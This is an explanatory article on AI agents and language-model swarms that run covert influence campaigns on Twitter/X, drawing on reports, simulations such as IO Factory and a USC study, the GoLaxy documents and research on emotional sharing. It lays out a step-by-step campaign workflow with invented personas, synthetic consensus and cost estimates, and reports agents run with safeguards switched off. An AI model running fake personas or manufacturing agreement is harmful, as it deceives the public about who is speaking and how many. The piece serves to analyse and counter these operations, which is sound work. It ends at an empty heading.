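# Manipulation of social media audiences by AI agents on Twitter/X

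## What an AI-run influence campaign is

An influence operation is an organised attempt to change what a public believes or does, usually while hiding who is behind it. Governments run them against foreign publics and their own citizens, and private firms run them for clients. In an AI-run campaign, software built on language models does some or all of the work of creating fake personas, writing and publishing their posts, reading the replies and other reactions, and adjusting the campaign in response. Twitter, renamed X in July 2023, is one of the main platforms for these campaigns, though the same operators often work on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok as well.

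*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein et al., 2023) distinguishes operations that persuade people from those that rouse people who already agree and those that merely distract. A distraction campaign succeeds if it draws readers' attention away from a story its operator dislikes. The messages in an influence campaign can be true or false.

Platforms police a narrower category called coordinated inauthentic behaviour, in which accounts under false identities work together to mislead people. According to its *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), Meta bases enforcement on the deception and the coordination, whatever the accounts post and whether the operators are foreign or domestic. The rule therefore doesn't cover a real person who posts nonsense under their own name, but it does cover a network of invented locals that shares only accurate news. One Russian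 network that Meta removed was promoting genuine Reuters and Politico articles about a Kremlin envoy.

### What a language model adds to a bot, and an agent to a language model

A bot is an account that posts or reacts automatically. The simplest kind follows a script that makes it repost, like, or publish a line from a prepared list at set times. Running a script on ten thousand accounts costs very little, but somebody has to write the lines. If the accounts share only a few dozen lines, anyone who searches for one of them can find the whole network.

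A language model is a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write new text on request. A bot connected to one is no longer limited to a stock of prewritten posts. The model can word one message a thousand different ways, in the style of a Texan rancher or a Berlin student, and can answer a stranger's reply within seconds. But it only produces text, so on its own it cannot open an account, publish a post or check whether anyone responded.

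An AI agent is a model that runs in a loop with other software. The operator supplies a goal, and the model produces a next step, such as opening a page or publishing a sentence. The software carries out the step and returns the result to the model as text, and the model then produces another step. Notes stored from earlier rounds let the loop run for a long time without anyone watching it. The feedback is the important part for a campaign, because the model can use the reactions to Monday's posts when it writes Tuesday's.

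Many such agents working together form an AI swarm. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) defines a swarm by five properties: its agents keep persistent identities and memory, coordinate toward shared goals while varying tone and content, adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond, need little human oversight, and can operate across platforms. Much of the paper's discussion of the damage swarms could do is projection, and is labelled as such.

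### From troll farms to language models

Modern influence campaigns were at first run largely by people. Swed and Giemza, in *Elections, AI, and Influence Campaigns*, date them to 2014, when Russia flooded Ukraine with mass-produced disinformation. The campaign aimed at the 2016 US election then employed hundreds of workers at the Internet Research Agency, a troll farm in St Petersburg, to run bots and fake accounts. Bots supplied the volume, pushing hashtags up Twitter's list of trending topics, but they were easy to spot because they repeated one another word for word. Twitter reweighted its trending algorithm to reduce their effect, and some well-funded state operators went back to carefully built personas (invented identities, each with a biography and a voice) that people ran by hand. Operators had to choose between cheap, repetitive bots and convincing but expensive personas. Goldstein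 and colleagues, drawing on a workshop of 30 experts in October 2021, forecast that language models would remove this trade-off. Lower costs would bring in more actors and favour firms for hire, campaigns would stop repeating the same text, chatbots would work on targets one to one, and small groups would be able to look much larger than they were. They cited small demonstrations, including one in which a student submitted machine-written comments to a public consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme. Volunteers could not tell the comments from human ones.

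Much of that forecast now describes what happens. Meta identified some use of generative AI in every coordinated network in its August 2026 report. The forecast deliberately focused on text and left out images and video, but Meta now routinely finds operators using AI for all three within a single persona or campaign. It also described the model mainly as a replacement for the writer, but AI has since proved able to replace the person operating the accounts too.

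### Four degrees of automation

"AI-run" can mean very different amounts of AI, and it helps to ask who writes and who posts.

At the lowest degree of automation, people write and post the messages. This is a troll farm, which needs paid staff who work in shifts and can pass for natives of the country they are addressing.

At the next degree of automation, AI writes the posts and people publish them. In *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026), OpenAI described a group, probably in China, that prompted ChatGPT in Chinese to write English comments in the voices of different Americans, complaining that data centres were raising household electricity bills. Accounts that were probably inauthentic posted the comments on X next to links to real news stories. The same group also asked ChatGPT for code to automate logging in and managing interactions on several platforms, so the line between this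 degree and fuller automation is not sharp.

AI can also write and post under human direction. Meta found a commercial operation in Israel in which people built the main pages and chose which countries to target and which narratives to promote. The operation had connected a company's AI model directly to clusters of automated accounts, which produced relevant-sounding comments in bulk to boost those pages, without anyone needing to paste the comments in.

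At the highest degree, agents run every stage. The first public account of this at any scale was *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*, published in the New York Times in September 2026. Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026) reported that hundreds of agents had opened networks of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok by themselves and filled them with false posts about politics. The operators used Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, alter and run privately, and in most cases had switched off the safeguards. People still chose the target and the goal.

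The highest degree is probably not very common so far. The New York Times report relies heavily on unnamed US officials and calls the campaigns crude. Meta wrote a month earlier that it had not yet seen threat actors use agents "extensively at scale". The two accounts are compatible, because a handful of crude campaigns is not extensive use. A higher degree means less labour per post, but not necessarily a more effective campaign. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) accepts that generative AI can raise the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but treats their influence on public opinion as an open question.

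### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

Three tests help identify manipulation by an account or network: whether it hides who is speaking, whether it fakes how many are speaking, and whether it works by bypassing the reader's judgement. These tests are based on the concerns of Schroeder and colleagues, who say well-meaning campaigners have to do without deception, impersonation and the emotional exploitation of human biases, and who also worry about fake agreement. Emotion, repetition and coordination don't make a campaign manipulative, because they are all part of ordinary persuasion. For example, charities frighten people about famine, and political parties drill their volunteers to repeat a slogan.

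Identity matters because readers weigh a claim by its source. They would read a complaint about electricity bills differently if they knew it came from a contractor to a Chinese provincial government rather than a mother in Ohio. The number of accounts matters because people treat agreement among strangers as evidence, which is sensible if the strangers reached their views independently. An operator who posts one opinion from 300 accounts makes it look as if 300 people hold it, a false impression called synthetic consensus. WDBO reported in September 2026 that the AI company Anthropic had caught groups creating hundreds of accounts that seemed to belong to ordinary people, then using them to amplify the same political view over a week.

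It is hard to tell when a post bypasses a reader's judgement, because an emotional response can be good judgement, as fear of a real flood is. A workable test is whether the appeal would survive if the reader stopped to check that the feeling fits the facts. One Russian campaign in Meta's report ran opinion surveys full of emotionally charged, leading questions, then advertised the answers as trustworthy statistics. Anyone who saw the questionnaire would discount the result. Many posts are harder to assess, which is a good reason for a platform's rule not to depend on content. An investigator can often establish who controls an account and how many others they control, but rarely whether a post bypassed somebody's judgement.

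A campaign bot that posts rally times and attacks on the opponent is not manipulative in itself if its profile names the candidate who runs it, because it hides nothing and counts as one voice. It could still manipulate people by undermining their judgement, for example by telling parents that the other side was coming for their children. The candidate's own speeches could do the same, so the automation is not what makes such a message manipulative. If the campaign added 500 accounts that praised the bot without disclosing who ran them, that praise would be manipulation even if the bot's own posts were not.

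A paid human troll who runs a dozen personas without AI still misleads readers about who is posting and how many people are posting, even if every post is calm and accurate.

A label on an AI account discloses that a machine is writing, as the name ChaosGPT did for an AI agent that posted on Twitter in 2023, but it may not disclose for whom. An account marked "AI" that a ministry secretly funds still conceals its sponsor, which is what readers most need to know. If the account also names its sponsor, it doesn't deceive readers about who is speaking, and a single such account doesn't deceive them about how many are speaking. Its appeals still need the same scrutiny as anyone else's. Schroeder and colleagues think that AI tools with clear disclosure and no impersonation might broaden civic participation, for instance by helping people who lack the time or language skills to take part.

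A campaign is manipulative if it misleads people about who is speaking or how many people are speaking. An emotional appeal that does neither is usually ordinary political persuasion.

### The parts of Twitter that matter

The basic unit is the post, a short text often accompanied by an image, a video or a link. A reply appears beneath someone else's post, where that person's audience may see it even if the replying account has no followers. Tagging another user with the @ sign notifies them. The Iranian agents in the New York Times report tagged journalists and politicians in their comments. A repost shows a post to the reposter's followers, with the reposter's implied endorsement.

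Following someone on Twitter is one-way and normally needs no permission. The map of who follows whom is called the follower graph, and its clusters correspond roughly to communities, such as supporters of a party, fans of a team or people in one profession. A message that stays inside a cluster reaches people who mostly agree already. It spreads further only if someone with followers elsewhere reposts it or the "For you" feed shows it to people outside the cluster. Feed ranking, the algorithm that selects and orders posts, fills that feed with posts from accounts the user follows and from strangers, largely according to predicted engagement, meaning likes, replies, reposts, clicks and viewing time. Fake engagement is therefore useful to a campaign because it makes a post look popular to people and may also lead the algorithm to show the post more widely.

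### The Breakout Scale

Counting likes and views is a poor way to compare campaigns, because a large total can come from one loyal community or from the operation's own accounts. Measuring changed opinions would be better, but outsiders seldom know what an operation was trying to achieve, and they cannot separate its effect from that of other news at the time. In *The Breakout Scale*, Nimmo (2020) proposed instead tracking how far the content travels from where the operator planted it, which outsiders can observe. The scale has six categories, and an operation can move down as well as up.

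| Category | What has happened | Example from Nimmo |
|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, no spread beyond the first community | A Polish operation on Twitter in 2017 produced 15,000 tweets in a few minutes and was back to zero within a couple of hours |
| Two | Spread on one platform, or presence on several with no spread | The pro-Chinese network Spamouflage Dragon ran hundreds of accounts and channels on YouTube, Facebook and Twitter; the reactions came from its own members |
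| Three | Spread through several communities on several platforms | The "Pizzagate" and QAnon conspiracy theories, before the mainstream press reported them |
| Four | Mainstream media carry the content | The Los Angeles Times embedded tweets from two Russian troll accounts in a January 2017 article about Starbucks and refugees |
| Five | A celebrity or politician repeats it | The musician Roger Waters repeated the false claim, which the Kremlin was spreading, that Syria's White Helmets rescue group was fake |
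| Six | A policy response or other concrete action follows, or the content calls for violence | Russian hackers' leak of Democratic Party emails in 2016 led the party's chairwoman to resign |

Most operations don't spread far. OpenAI rated a recent one on X as Category One. It spread false claims that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised, and most of its posts drew little or no visible engagement.

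Nimmo's scale ranks campaigns by their potential effect, which can be much larger than their actual effect. In May 2016, Russian trolls organised two opposing rallies in Houston and invited one side to bring firearms. Fewer than a dozen people came to one rally and about 60 to the other, and nobody was hurt. Nimmo still puts the case in Category Six, the highest, because of the danger. That rating is right for an investigator deciding what to deal with first, but it would be badly wrong as a measure of what the trolls accomplished.

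AI also exposes a gap at the low end of the scale. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026) argues that the scale suits operations that try to go viral but misses those that do not. It cites a service Anthropic uncovered in 2025 that used fake personas to promote political narratives for clients. Anthropic had asked for measures of relationship-building and of how well such personas fit into a community. For example, a persona that spent six months becoming a trusted regular among forty local activists would stay in Category One throughout.

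## How an automated campaign works, step by step

Suppose a freight company wants the government to cancel a planned railway, and hires a contractor who uses AI agents on X to turn people along the route against the project. The agents' work has eight steps: setting a goal, studying the audience, inventing personas, opening accounts, writing, posting, measuring the response and revising the plan. After the last step, the agents usually return to writing, and sometimes to an earlier step.

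The railway is invented, but researchers have simulated campaigns with much the same structure. For *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) built an artificial social network in which language models play both the operators and the public. The researchers divide a campaign into ten phases, and their software records what happens in each.

### From a goal to working accounts

The contractor's staff write down the client's goal, and a model expands it into a brief that sets out which claims to push, which groups to reach and what to count as progress. The agents work from this brief, so a mistake in it affects every later step. One easy mistake is to choose a target because software can count it. If the client wants a railway cancelled, for example, nobody can measure week by week how close that is, so the brief might target uses of a hashtag instead. The agents could then increase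 those uses without changing anybody's view of the railway.

Next the agents study the audience. They collect public posts, follower lists and local news, and the model summarises what each community talks about and whom it listens to. For example, the model might report that farmers along the route fear losing land while commuters mostly complain about fares. In IO Factory this phase produces summaries of the population, its network and its susceptibility, and the operators post nothing during it. Staff then pick the groups to address. The summary can easily be wrong, because people who post about railways are not representative of the people who live near one, and a model will write a confident profile of someone from as few as three posts.

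The model then drafts messages and invents personas to post them. IO Factory stores each candidate message as a structured record with a core claim, emotional hooks, keywords and an estimate of how plausible or effective it will be. For the railway, one record might pair the claim that trains frighten livestock with a farmer's pride in his herd. The software stores each persona as a similar record and gives it back to the model before each post. Staff who know the region need to check both the messages and the personas, since the model may well write that the farmer goes to a market that closed in 2009. Personas also become less consistent over time. If the stored notes omit that a man's wife died in March, his account may mention her holiday plans in June.

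A persona needs an account, and a language model helps much less with this step. Agents can fill in forms and follow people, but X decides whether to allow an account and whether to keep it, and few people have a reason to follow a stranger with no history. The contractor's staff still supply the money and equipment and step in when something breaks. If the step works, the persona has an account with some connections in the follower graph. If X later removes the account, the campaign also loses its followers and past conversations, and a new biography doesn't restore them. Simulations mostly skip this difficulty because the researchers give every operator an account.

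### From a draft to a revised plan

To write a reply, the model takes in the brief, the persona's notes and the post it is answering, and returns a few sentences. Some operators have a person approve each draft, while others post drafts without review. The replies can have the usual chatbot faults, such as invented facts, answers that miss the point, and a uniform tone that becomes obvious across fifty accounts.

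An agent sees part of the feed and picks one action, such as answering a commuter, reposting another persona or doing nothing. In IO Factory, the model proposes the action, and separate software checks it against the rules before carrying it out. A real operator can have a staff member do this check, at least for risky posts. Published posts often get no response, because a post reaches nobody until the feed shows it to someone. Olejnik and colleagues therefore log publication, visibility and exposure as separate events. If a contractor counted only posts, a thousand complaints about the railway would look like a success even if nobody had read them.

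The agents then collect likes, replies, reposts and new followers. A model can sort the replies into supportive and hostile ones, which a simple count cannot do, and score each message. People decide which score matters, but none of the scores measures belief. IO Factory illustrates the problem because it simulates citizens whose "beliefs" can be looked up. In one experiment, the operators promoted trust in Russia and support for eating insects. Attitudes on both shifted by almost the same amount, but Russia featured in 2.9% of the citizens' own posts and insects in only 1.0%. An operator watching the conversation would have concluded that the Russian message was working about three times as well.

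Finally, a model compares the scores with the brief and proposes changes. IO Factory gives this job to a "manager" agent that never posts, but reads a summary of progress, sends private guidance to the operators, and can return the campaign to an earlier phase. In a real campaign, people would still decide whether to continue and whether the client would accept a new line of attack. Revision is unreliable when the numbers are small, because the difference between four likes and seven is mostly luck. Even when the numbers are large, it can favor popular posts that don't serve the campaign's purpose. If jokes about the transport minister get the most reposts, the agents will write more of them, and after a month the contractor's account may be popular for its comedy but rarely mention the railway.

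### What makes a swarm different from a botnet

One agent with one account could run this whole loop. Schroeder and colleagues list five advances that matter when thousands of agents run it together.

AI agents can coordinate without constant central command. Instead of following a fixed script, they can adapt locally and synchronise with a central node from time to time, so an observer may find it hard to tell which behaviour was ordered. They can map a social network, find its communities and join them with messages suited to each community's beliefs. They can also imitate ordinary users, which makes the older method of searching for accounts that behave too much alike less effective.

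The fourth advance is self-improvement through testing. An A/B test shows people two versions of a message and keeps whichever does better. Schroeder and colleagues think that swarms with enough feedback could run millions of small A/B tests and spread the winning versions faster than any human team. The fifth is persistence. Agents can run indefinitely without breaks, so a swarm can stay in a community for years and shift how its members talk.

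In a 2025 draft of the paper, Schroeder and colleagues expected human operators to keep steering swarms in the near term, with the agents adapting only to a limited degree. They added that even a self-optimising swarm can't improve without measurable feedback. On X, there is plenty of feedback about how much attention a post gets, but almost none about whether it changed anyone's mind. A swarm that improves itself will therefore probably get better at winning reposts well before it gets better at persuading people.

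An operation can have only some of these abilities. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) recommends measuring the degree of each property instead of asking whether an operation is a swarm. It suggests looking for signs that people are still in charge, such as human edits to machine-written messages, or many accounts using the same narrative templates.

### The University of Southern California simulation

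Researchers have most directly examined one advance, the ability of agents to coordinate without central command. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would work together if nobody directed their posts. The researchers placed 50 agents, all running on the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B, in a simulated version of X. Ten were operators told to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter users from the 2020 US election, and half of these users leaned toward the campaign's side. In each of 50 rounds, an agent saw up to 100 posts and could post, comment, repost, follow someone or stay silent.

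The researchers ran the simulation ten times under each of three conditions. In the first, the operators knew only the goal. In the second, they also had a list of their teammates. In the third, they also held a private strategy session every five rounds, where each agent read performance summaries and made three recommendations. A separate coordinating agent then ranked the recommendations and sent the five most popular back to the group.

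The researchers measured coordination by who interacted with whom and how similar the operators' output was. Density is the share of possible links between operators that actually formed, and reciprocity is the share of links that ran both ways. Text similarity measures how close posts are in meaning, where 1 is a perfect match. A cascade is a post plus all the reposts and replies that descend from it.

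| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Strategy sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of operators' reposts that went to other operators | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Density of links between operators | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Reciprocity | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Similarity of operators' posts | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Overlap in what operators reposted | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Average cascade size | 3.74 | 4.22 | 4.37 |
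| Reposts by ordinary users, per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |

Orlando and colleagues conclude that knowing one's teammates produces nearly as much coordination as explicit planning. This holds for the network, where operators who knew their teammates formed links at least as dense as those who also held meetings. It holds less well for the content, since the list of teammates accounted for only a fifth of the total rise in text similarity and under half of the rise in overlapping reposts. The agents' stated reasons suggest that they were copying what had already succeeded. One said it wanted to repost a message because several teammates had already engaged with it.

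When the operators coordinated, ordinary users reposted their content more but did not comment more often, and the operators' audience did not become more diverse. Coordination also did not significantly change how many times a user had to see the hashtag before adopting it.

The prompts that the researchers published show that operators in the teammate condition received their teammates' names along with an order to coordinate actively with them, which warned that "coordination is not optional". Because the names and the order arrived together, the experiment can't establish Ballon's (2026) claim, in *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns*, that simply telling the agents who their teammates were made the difference. It does show that agents can turn a general order to cooperate into specific mutual support without a person choosing the posts, although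 people still set the goal and picked the team.

In a larger version with 500 agents, 100 of them operators, the teammate and strategy conditions again produced more coordination than the goal alone. Agents running on smaller models did worse, often failing to write campaign posts that fitted their context.

### What a simulation cannot show

The "ordinary users" in these experiments are language models too. When one of them adopts a hashtag, this reflects how Llama 3.3 continues a text about a user with a certain profile, and a real voter may respond differently. Orlando and colleagues also left out moderation and account suspensions, and made one account in five an operator, a much higher proportion than in real campaigns. They present the results as comparisons between conditions and caution against reading them as estimates of real-world impact. Luceri told Ballon that the threat was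 already technically possible. The experiment supports that claim but doesn't show that such a campaign would be effective.

IO Factory has a larger population but the same limitation, because the researchers wrote the rule that changes attitudes. Its main experiments compared 13 pairs of runs, each with 10,000 simulated citizens, and added 1,000 operators to one run in each pair. The effect of the campaign is the change in attitudes with operators present minus the change without them. On a scale from 0 to 10, the operators raised trust in Russia by 0.13 points and lowered trust in public institutions by 0.34. To update attitudes, the software multiplies seven numbers for each post that a citizen sees, including the citizen's trust in the source, a discount for repetition and another model's rating of how persuasive the post is. Doubling the rate at which attitudes respond would produce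 larger effects from the same campaign. Olejnik and colleagues state that their figures do not estimate real persuasion.

Simulation is more useful for separating mechanisms that occur together in real life. Many accounts might have more influence than one because more people see their message, or because agreement makes it more convincing. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026) held exposure equal and found no reliable advantage for several coordinated sources over a single one. If people behaved the same way, coordination would matter mainly because it gets posts seen. However, the paper limits its claims to language-model agents, and experiments on people are needed to test whether they respond to synthetic consensus.

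### GoLaxy's design and the evidence of its use

The most complete public description of such a system comes from the internal documents of GoLaxy, a Beijing company affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Vanderbilt University obtained 399 pages of these documents, and two Vanderbilt researchers, Goldstein and Benson, made them public in *The GoLaxy Documents*. GoLaxy publicly sells data analysis, but in the files it claims that it can reshape public opinion for the Chinese government with a product called the Smart Propaganda System, or GoPro, according to a New York Times report reproduced by the AI Incident Database.

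The system is designed to carry out most steps of a campaign. According to Lawfare, it collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and generates personas. Goldstein and Benson write in an essay in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) that it tailors content to a person's values, beliefs, emotional tendencies and vulnerabilities. The company's own list of abilities, which Thomson quotes in The Register, includes awareness of political situations, real-time targeting and content creation, and "rapid counterattacks".

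There is much less evidence that GoLaxy has used all this. Vanderbilt University (2025) says that the company "apparently deployed" AI-driven campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. The Record adds the United States as a possible location, and Firstpost reports that GoLaxy had collected data on American lawmakers, which would at most be preparation for a campaign. GoLaxy claims in its own files that it has "already produced certain political effects", but it has an obvious reason to impress its customers. It told the press that it had not developed a bot network or psychological profiling tools aimed at individuals, and that no government agency controls it. Defense One (2025) found no public confirmation of direct government control, though the researchers told it that the documents indicate work with senior intelligence, party and military bodies.

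*Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) draws on the same files, along with Chinese procurement records and company websites, and gives a more modest account. The fake accounts in the files were at an early stage and did not yet appear to be running sophisticated campaigns. GoLaxy was experimenting with systems that produce and distribute comments, reposts and likes on their own, but fully autonomous systems seemed to be largely in testing across the industry. The documents also suggest that the company had trouble creating personas on Facebook and was short of money. These admissions deserve more weight than the company's boasts because it had nothing to gain by inventing failures.

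Most products that compete with GoLaxy's still organise human labour. Ohlberg describes a "smart" commenting system from another Beijing firm whose three main features are monitoring staff, simplifying their tasks and evaluating their performance. Goldstein and Benson call AI-driven propaganda operational and sophisticated, but Ohlberg's evidence suggests that what GoLaxy has put into operation is much simpler than its sophisticated design.

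### What a reply costs

*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) collects the few publicly available figures on what trolls earn. In 2022 a Russian reporter successfully interviewed for a job at Cyber Front Z, a firm apparently related to the Internet Research Agency. The job paid between $1.41 and $2.78 an hour, and the firm expected 200 comments per shift, or about 20 to 25 an hour.

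Suppose the railway contractor wants 10,000 replies. The example below rests on these assumptions:

- A person earns $2.20 an hour and writes 22 replies an hour, so each reply costs 10 cents.
- A model reads 2,000 tokens (short pieces of text) for each reply, covering the brief, the persona and the conversation. It generates 300 more, most of them reasoning that nobody sees.
- The contractor pays the standard list prices that OpenAI charges for its GPT-6 models. Per million tokens read and written, these are $0.10 and $0.50 for Luna, $2 and $10 for Sol, and $10 and $50 for Astra.
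- Where a person reviews the drafts, reviewing is five times as fast as writing, and half of the drafts are usable.

| Who writes | 10,000 replies, no review | 10,000 replies, with human review |
|---|---|---|
| Person | $1,000 | – |
| GPT-6 Luna | $3.50 | $407 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $70 | $540 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $350 | $1,100 |

The second column uses Musser's formula, which adds the cost of reviewing a draft to the cost of generating it, then divides the sum by the share of drafts that are usable. With Sol, that is (2 cents + 0.7 cents) ÷ 0.5, or 5.4 cents a reply.

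Without review, even the most expensive model costs about a third as much as a badly paid troll, and the cheapest costs almost nothing. Review removes much of the saving. Nearly all of Luna's $407 cost is reviewers' wages, so a cheaper model would hardly reduce the total, but a more reliable one would. Astra with review costs more than the troll on these assumptions, but if 90% of its drafts were usable, the total would fall to about $611. Higher wages also make automation cheaper relative to human writers. At 44 cents a post, Musser's average across several Russian operations, human writers would cost $4,400 for the job and Astra with review would cost $2,460.

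The ratios in the table are more informative than the dollar amounts, because the wages are four years old and operators who run open-weight models pay for hardware instead of paying list prices. Using 2023 prices, Musser similarly concluded that a model saves money if roughly a quarter of its output is usable, and that a very reliable one can cut content costs by up to 70%.

Musser's model covers the cost of writing text but leaves out the cost of maintaining fake accounts and finding the right places to post, which may be higher for some operations. Musser also assumes that the operator can hire people who write the language. Ohlberg reports that Chinese firms are short of staff with good enough foreign language skills for campaigns abroad. For these firms, a language model that writes fluent English may be worth having even if it saves no money.

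## Why emotional posts spread on Twitter

Emotional posts spread because readers repost, reply to and like them, and because feed ranking shows a post to more people when it predicts such reactions. Outsiders have trouble separating these two effects, since a repost count depends on both how many people saw a post and how strongly they responded. Most of the evidence about readers comes from counting reposts, while the evidence about ranking comes from code the company has published and from experiments that changed what people saw.

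### Words that are both moral and emotional

The best-known finding, about single words, comes from *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (Brady, Wills and colleagues, 2017). The researchers collected 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They used two existing dictionaries, one of moral words and one of emotional words, to sort the vocabulary into words that were only moral, such as "duty", words that were only emotional, such as "fear", and 159 words that were both, such as "hate". They then estimated how a tweet's retweets varied with the number of words of each kind, controlling for the author's follower count and verified status and whether the tweet had a link, image or video.

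Each extra moral-emotional word in a tweet was associated with about 20% more retweets, so three extra words would be associated with about 73% more (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.73). Purely moral words made no measurable difference on two of the topics and were associated with 4% more retweets on climate change. Purely emotional words were associated with 15% more retweets on same-sex marriage and 8% more on climate change, but no increase on gun control. These percentages apply to small numbers, since at least 70% of the tweets on each topic got no retweets.

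The emotions that helped tweets spread varied by topic. Tweets about same-sex marriage were mostly celebratory, and each positive moral-emotional word in them went with 92% more retweets and each negative one with 13% fewer. In tweets about climate change, it was the negative words that went with more retweets. Anger went with more sharing on climate change and less on same-sex marriage, while disgust had no significant effect. Only sadness had a consistent result. It went with about 27% fewer retweets on average, perhaps because it is a low-arousal emotion that leaves people less inclined to act. An agent that tests messages and keeps the ones that get reposted would therefore probably drift towards the mood a community already has, which might be pride or joy.

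The extra sharing also happened mostly among people who already agreed. Brady and colleagues estimated each user's politics from the accounts they followed, then compared retweets within political camps with retweets between them. The effect of a moral-emotional word was 34% stronger within camps on climate change and 20% stronger on gun control, though the gun control result was barely statistically significant. There was no clear difference on same-sex marriage. Moral outrage may therefore help a post spread within a community more than beyond it, but an operation moves up the Breakout Scale by spreading beyond its original community.

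### The dispute over replication

Four years later, Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021) reanalyzed the original data in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks* and got the same results. They then applied the method to six other collections of political tweets and found the effect in only two, one about COVID-19 and one about the Mueller report on Russian interference in the 2016 US election. The COVID-19 effect disappeared once they added the original study's controls. In the other four, moral-emotional words had either no significant relation to sharing or a negative one.

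They also tested a deliberately absurd theory, that tweets spread because they contain the letters X, Y and Z. This "XYZ contagion" appeared in four of the six collections, and the letter count predicted sharing better than the count of moral-emotional words did in five. People don't repost tweets because of these letters, but the letter count may stand in for something else, such as the length of the tweet. The same could be true of angry words. In a sample of hundreds of thousands of tweets, many variables will have a highly significant correlation with retweets.

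Some of the failed replications are weaker evidence than they seem. The four collections that showed no positive effect lacked the information needed for the original controls, and two of them had fewer than 6,000 tweets. The one on the 2016 election contained only tweets with more than 1,000 retweets, which removes most of the difference between posts that spread and posts that don't. The #MeToo collection had 151,035 tweets, so its result is harder to dismiss.

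Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025) replied in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*. They planned their analysis in advance, repeated the original study on 849,266 new messages and found a smaller effect. They also pooled 27 studies from five laboratories, covering 4.8 million observations, and found an even smaller average effect.

| Study | Data | Change in sharing per extra moral-emotional word |
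|---|---|---|
| Brady and colleagues, 2017 | Gun control | +19% |
| | Same-sex marriage | +17% |
| | Climate change | +24% |
| Burton and colleagues, 2021 | Mueller report | +27% |
| | COVID-19 | +1%, not significant |
| | #MeToo, Women's March, Brexit, 2016 US election | No significant change, or a decrease |
| Brady and colleagues, 2025 | Preregistered replication | +15% |
| | Pooled estimate from 27 studies | +12% |

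The pooled estimate makes it unlikely that the original result was a fluke. It doesn't resolve the XYZ objection, though, because finding the same correlation in more tweets can't show that the words cause the sharing. Perhaps people use moral language when something outrageous has happened, and others share their posts because of the event rather than the wording.

The results also depend heavily on how researchers measure morality. *Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data* (Cheng, Rice and colleagues, 2025), a work in progress, used a language model to code tweets for moral content instead of counting words from a list. Moral content then predicted retweets in seven of the nine collections that the two camps had used, and in tweets about COVID-19 it was associated with more than three times as many retweets. The analysis tested whether a post had any moral content, holding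 emotional and moral-emotional words constant, so this effect differs from the earlier one. In a benchmark, the language model matched human coders on only 72% of tweets, against 68% to 70% for the word lists, so slightly better measurement probably doesn't explain such a large increase.

### Who posts, and about whom

A post's target may affect how widely it is shared more than its vocabulary does. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* covers 2.7 million posts by news organisations and politicians on Facebook and Twitter. Language about the opposing political side was associated with an increase in sharing 6.7 times as large as that for moral-emotional language and 4.8 times as large as that for negative emotion. In the railway example, a post about what the other party is doing to farmers would probably spread further than an equally angry post about noise.

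Those posts came from prominent accounts, however, so the findings may not apply to AI personas, most of which pose as ordinary people. Schöne, Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Negative expressions are shared more on Twitter for public figures*, found that negativity increases sharing more for public figures than for ordinary users. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*, which studies Chinese social media, reports instead that unverified users gained the most from emotional language, while verified or institutional accounts gained less. The two studies differ in platform, country and measure of emotion, so they may both be right. The Chinese study also found that moral-emotional wording helped posts spread when a controversy was about individuals, but helped less, or even reduced sharing, when it was about how institutions govern.

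### How likes teach people to express outrage

Readers also post, and the reactions they get influence what they write next. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier to recognise moral outrage. They defined it as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived wrong, together with blame or a wish to punish. They ran the classifier on 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. About half of these people had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court, and the others about a passenger whom United Airlines had dragged off a plane.

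When a user's outrage earned twice as many likes and shares as usual one day, that user expressed 2% to 3% more outrage on the next day they tweeted. The effect is small, but it can recur every time the person posts. It was weaker among longtime Twitter users, who had presumably already learned what their followers liked. It was also weaker in politically extreme networks, where people expressed more outrage to begin with, whatever their own politics.

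Tracking people over time can't establish that likes caused the change, so the researchers added two experiments with 120 participants each. Participants scrolled through 12 tweets on an imitation of Twitter, then chose 30 times whether to post an outraged tweet or a neutral one. In the first experiment, outrage earned more likes, and people chose it increasingly often. Participants whose first feed was three-quarters outrage started out choosing an outraged tweet at odds of about five to one. However, the researchers had given participants an incentive to collect likes, so the experiments show that people can learn which posts earn likes when they are trying to get them, but not how many users are trying to.

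These findings don't measure how angry anyone was. *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, by Brady, Luo and colleagues, asked Twitter users how outraged they felt when they tweeted, then asked other people to judge the same tweets. The observers consistently saw more outrage than the users reported. A community can therefore look angrier than its members are, and newcomers who copy its tone will copy that exaggerated anger. An operator who controls hundreds of accounts could make the community look angrier still by filling its feed with outrage and liking real members' angrier posts. The likes in these studies weren't from fake accounts, but users can't easily tell fake likes from real ones.

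### Whether reading emotion makes people emotional

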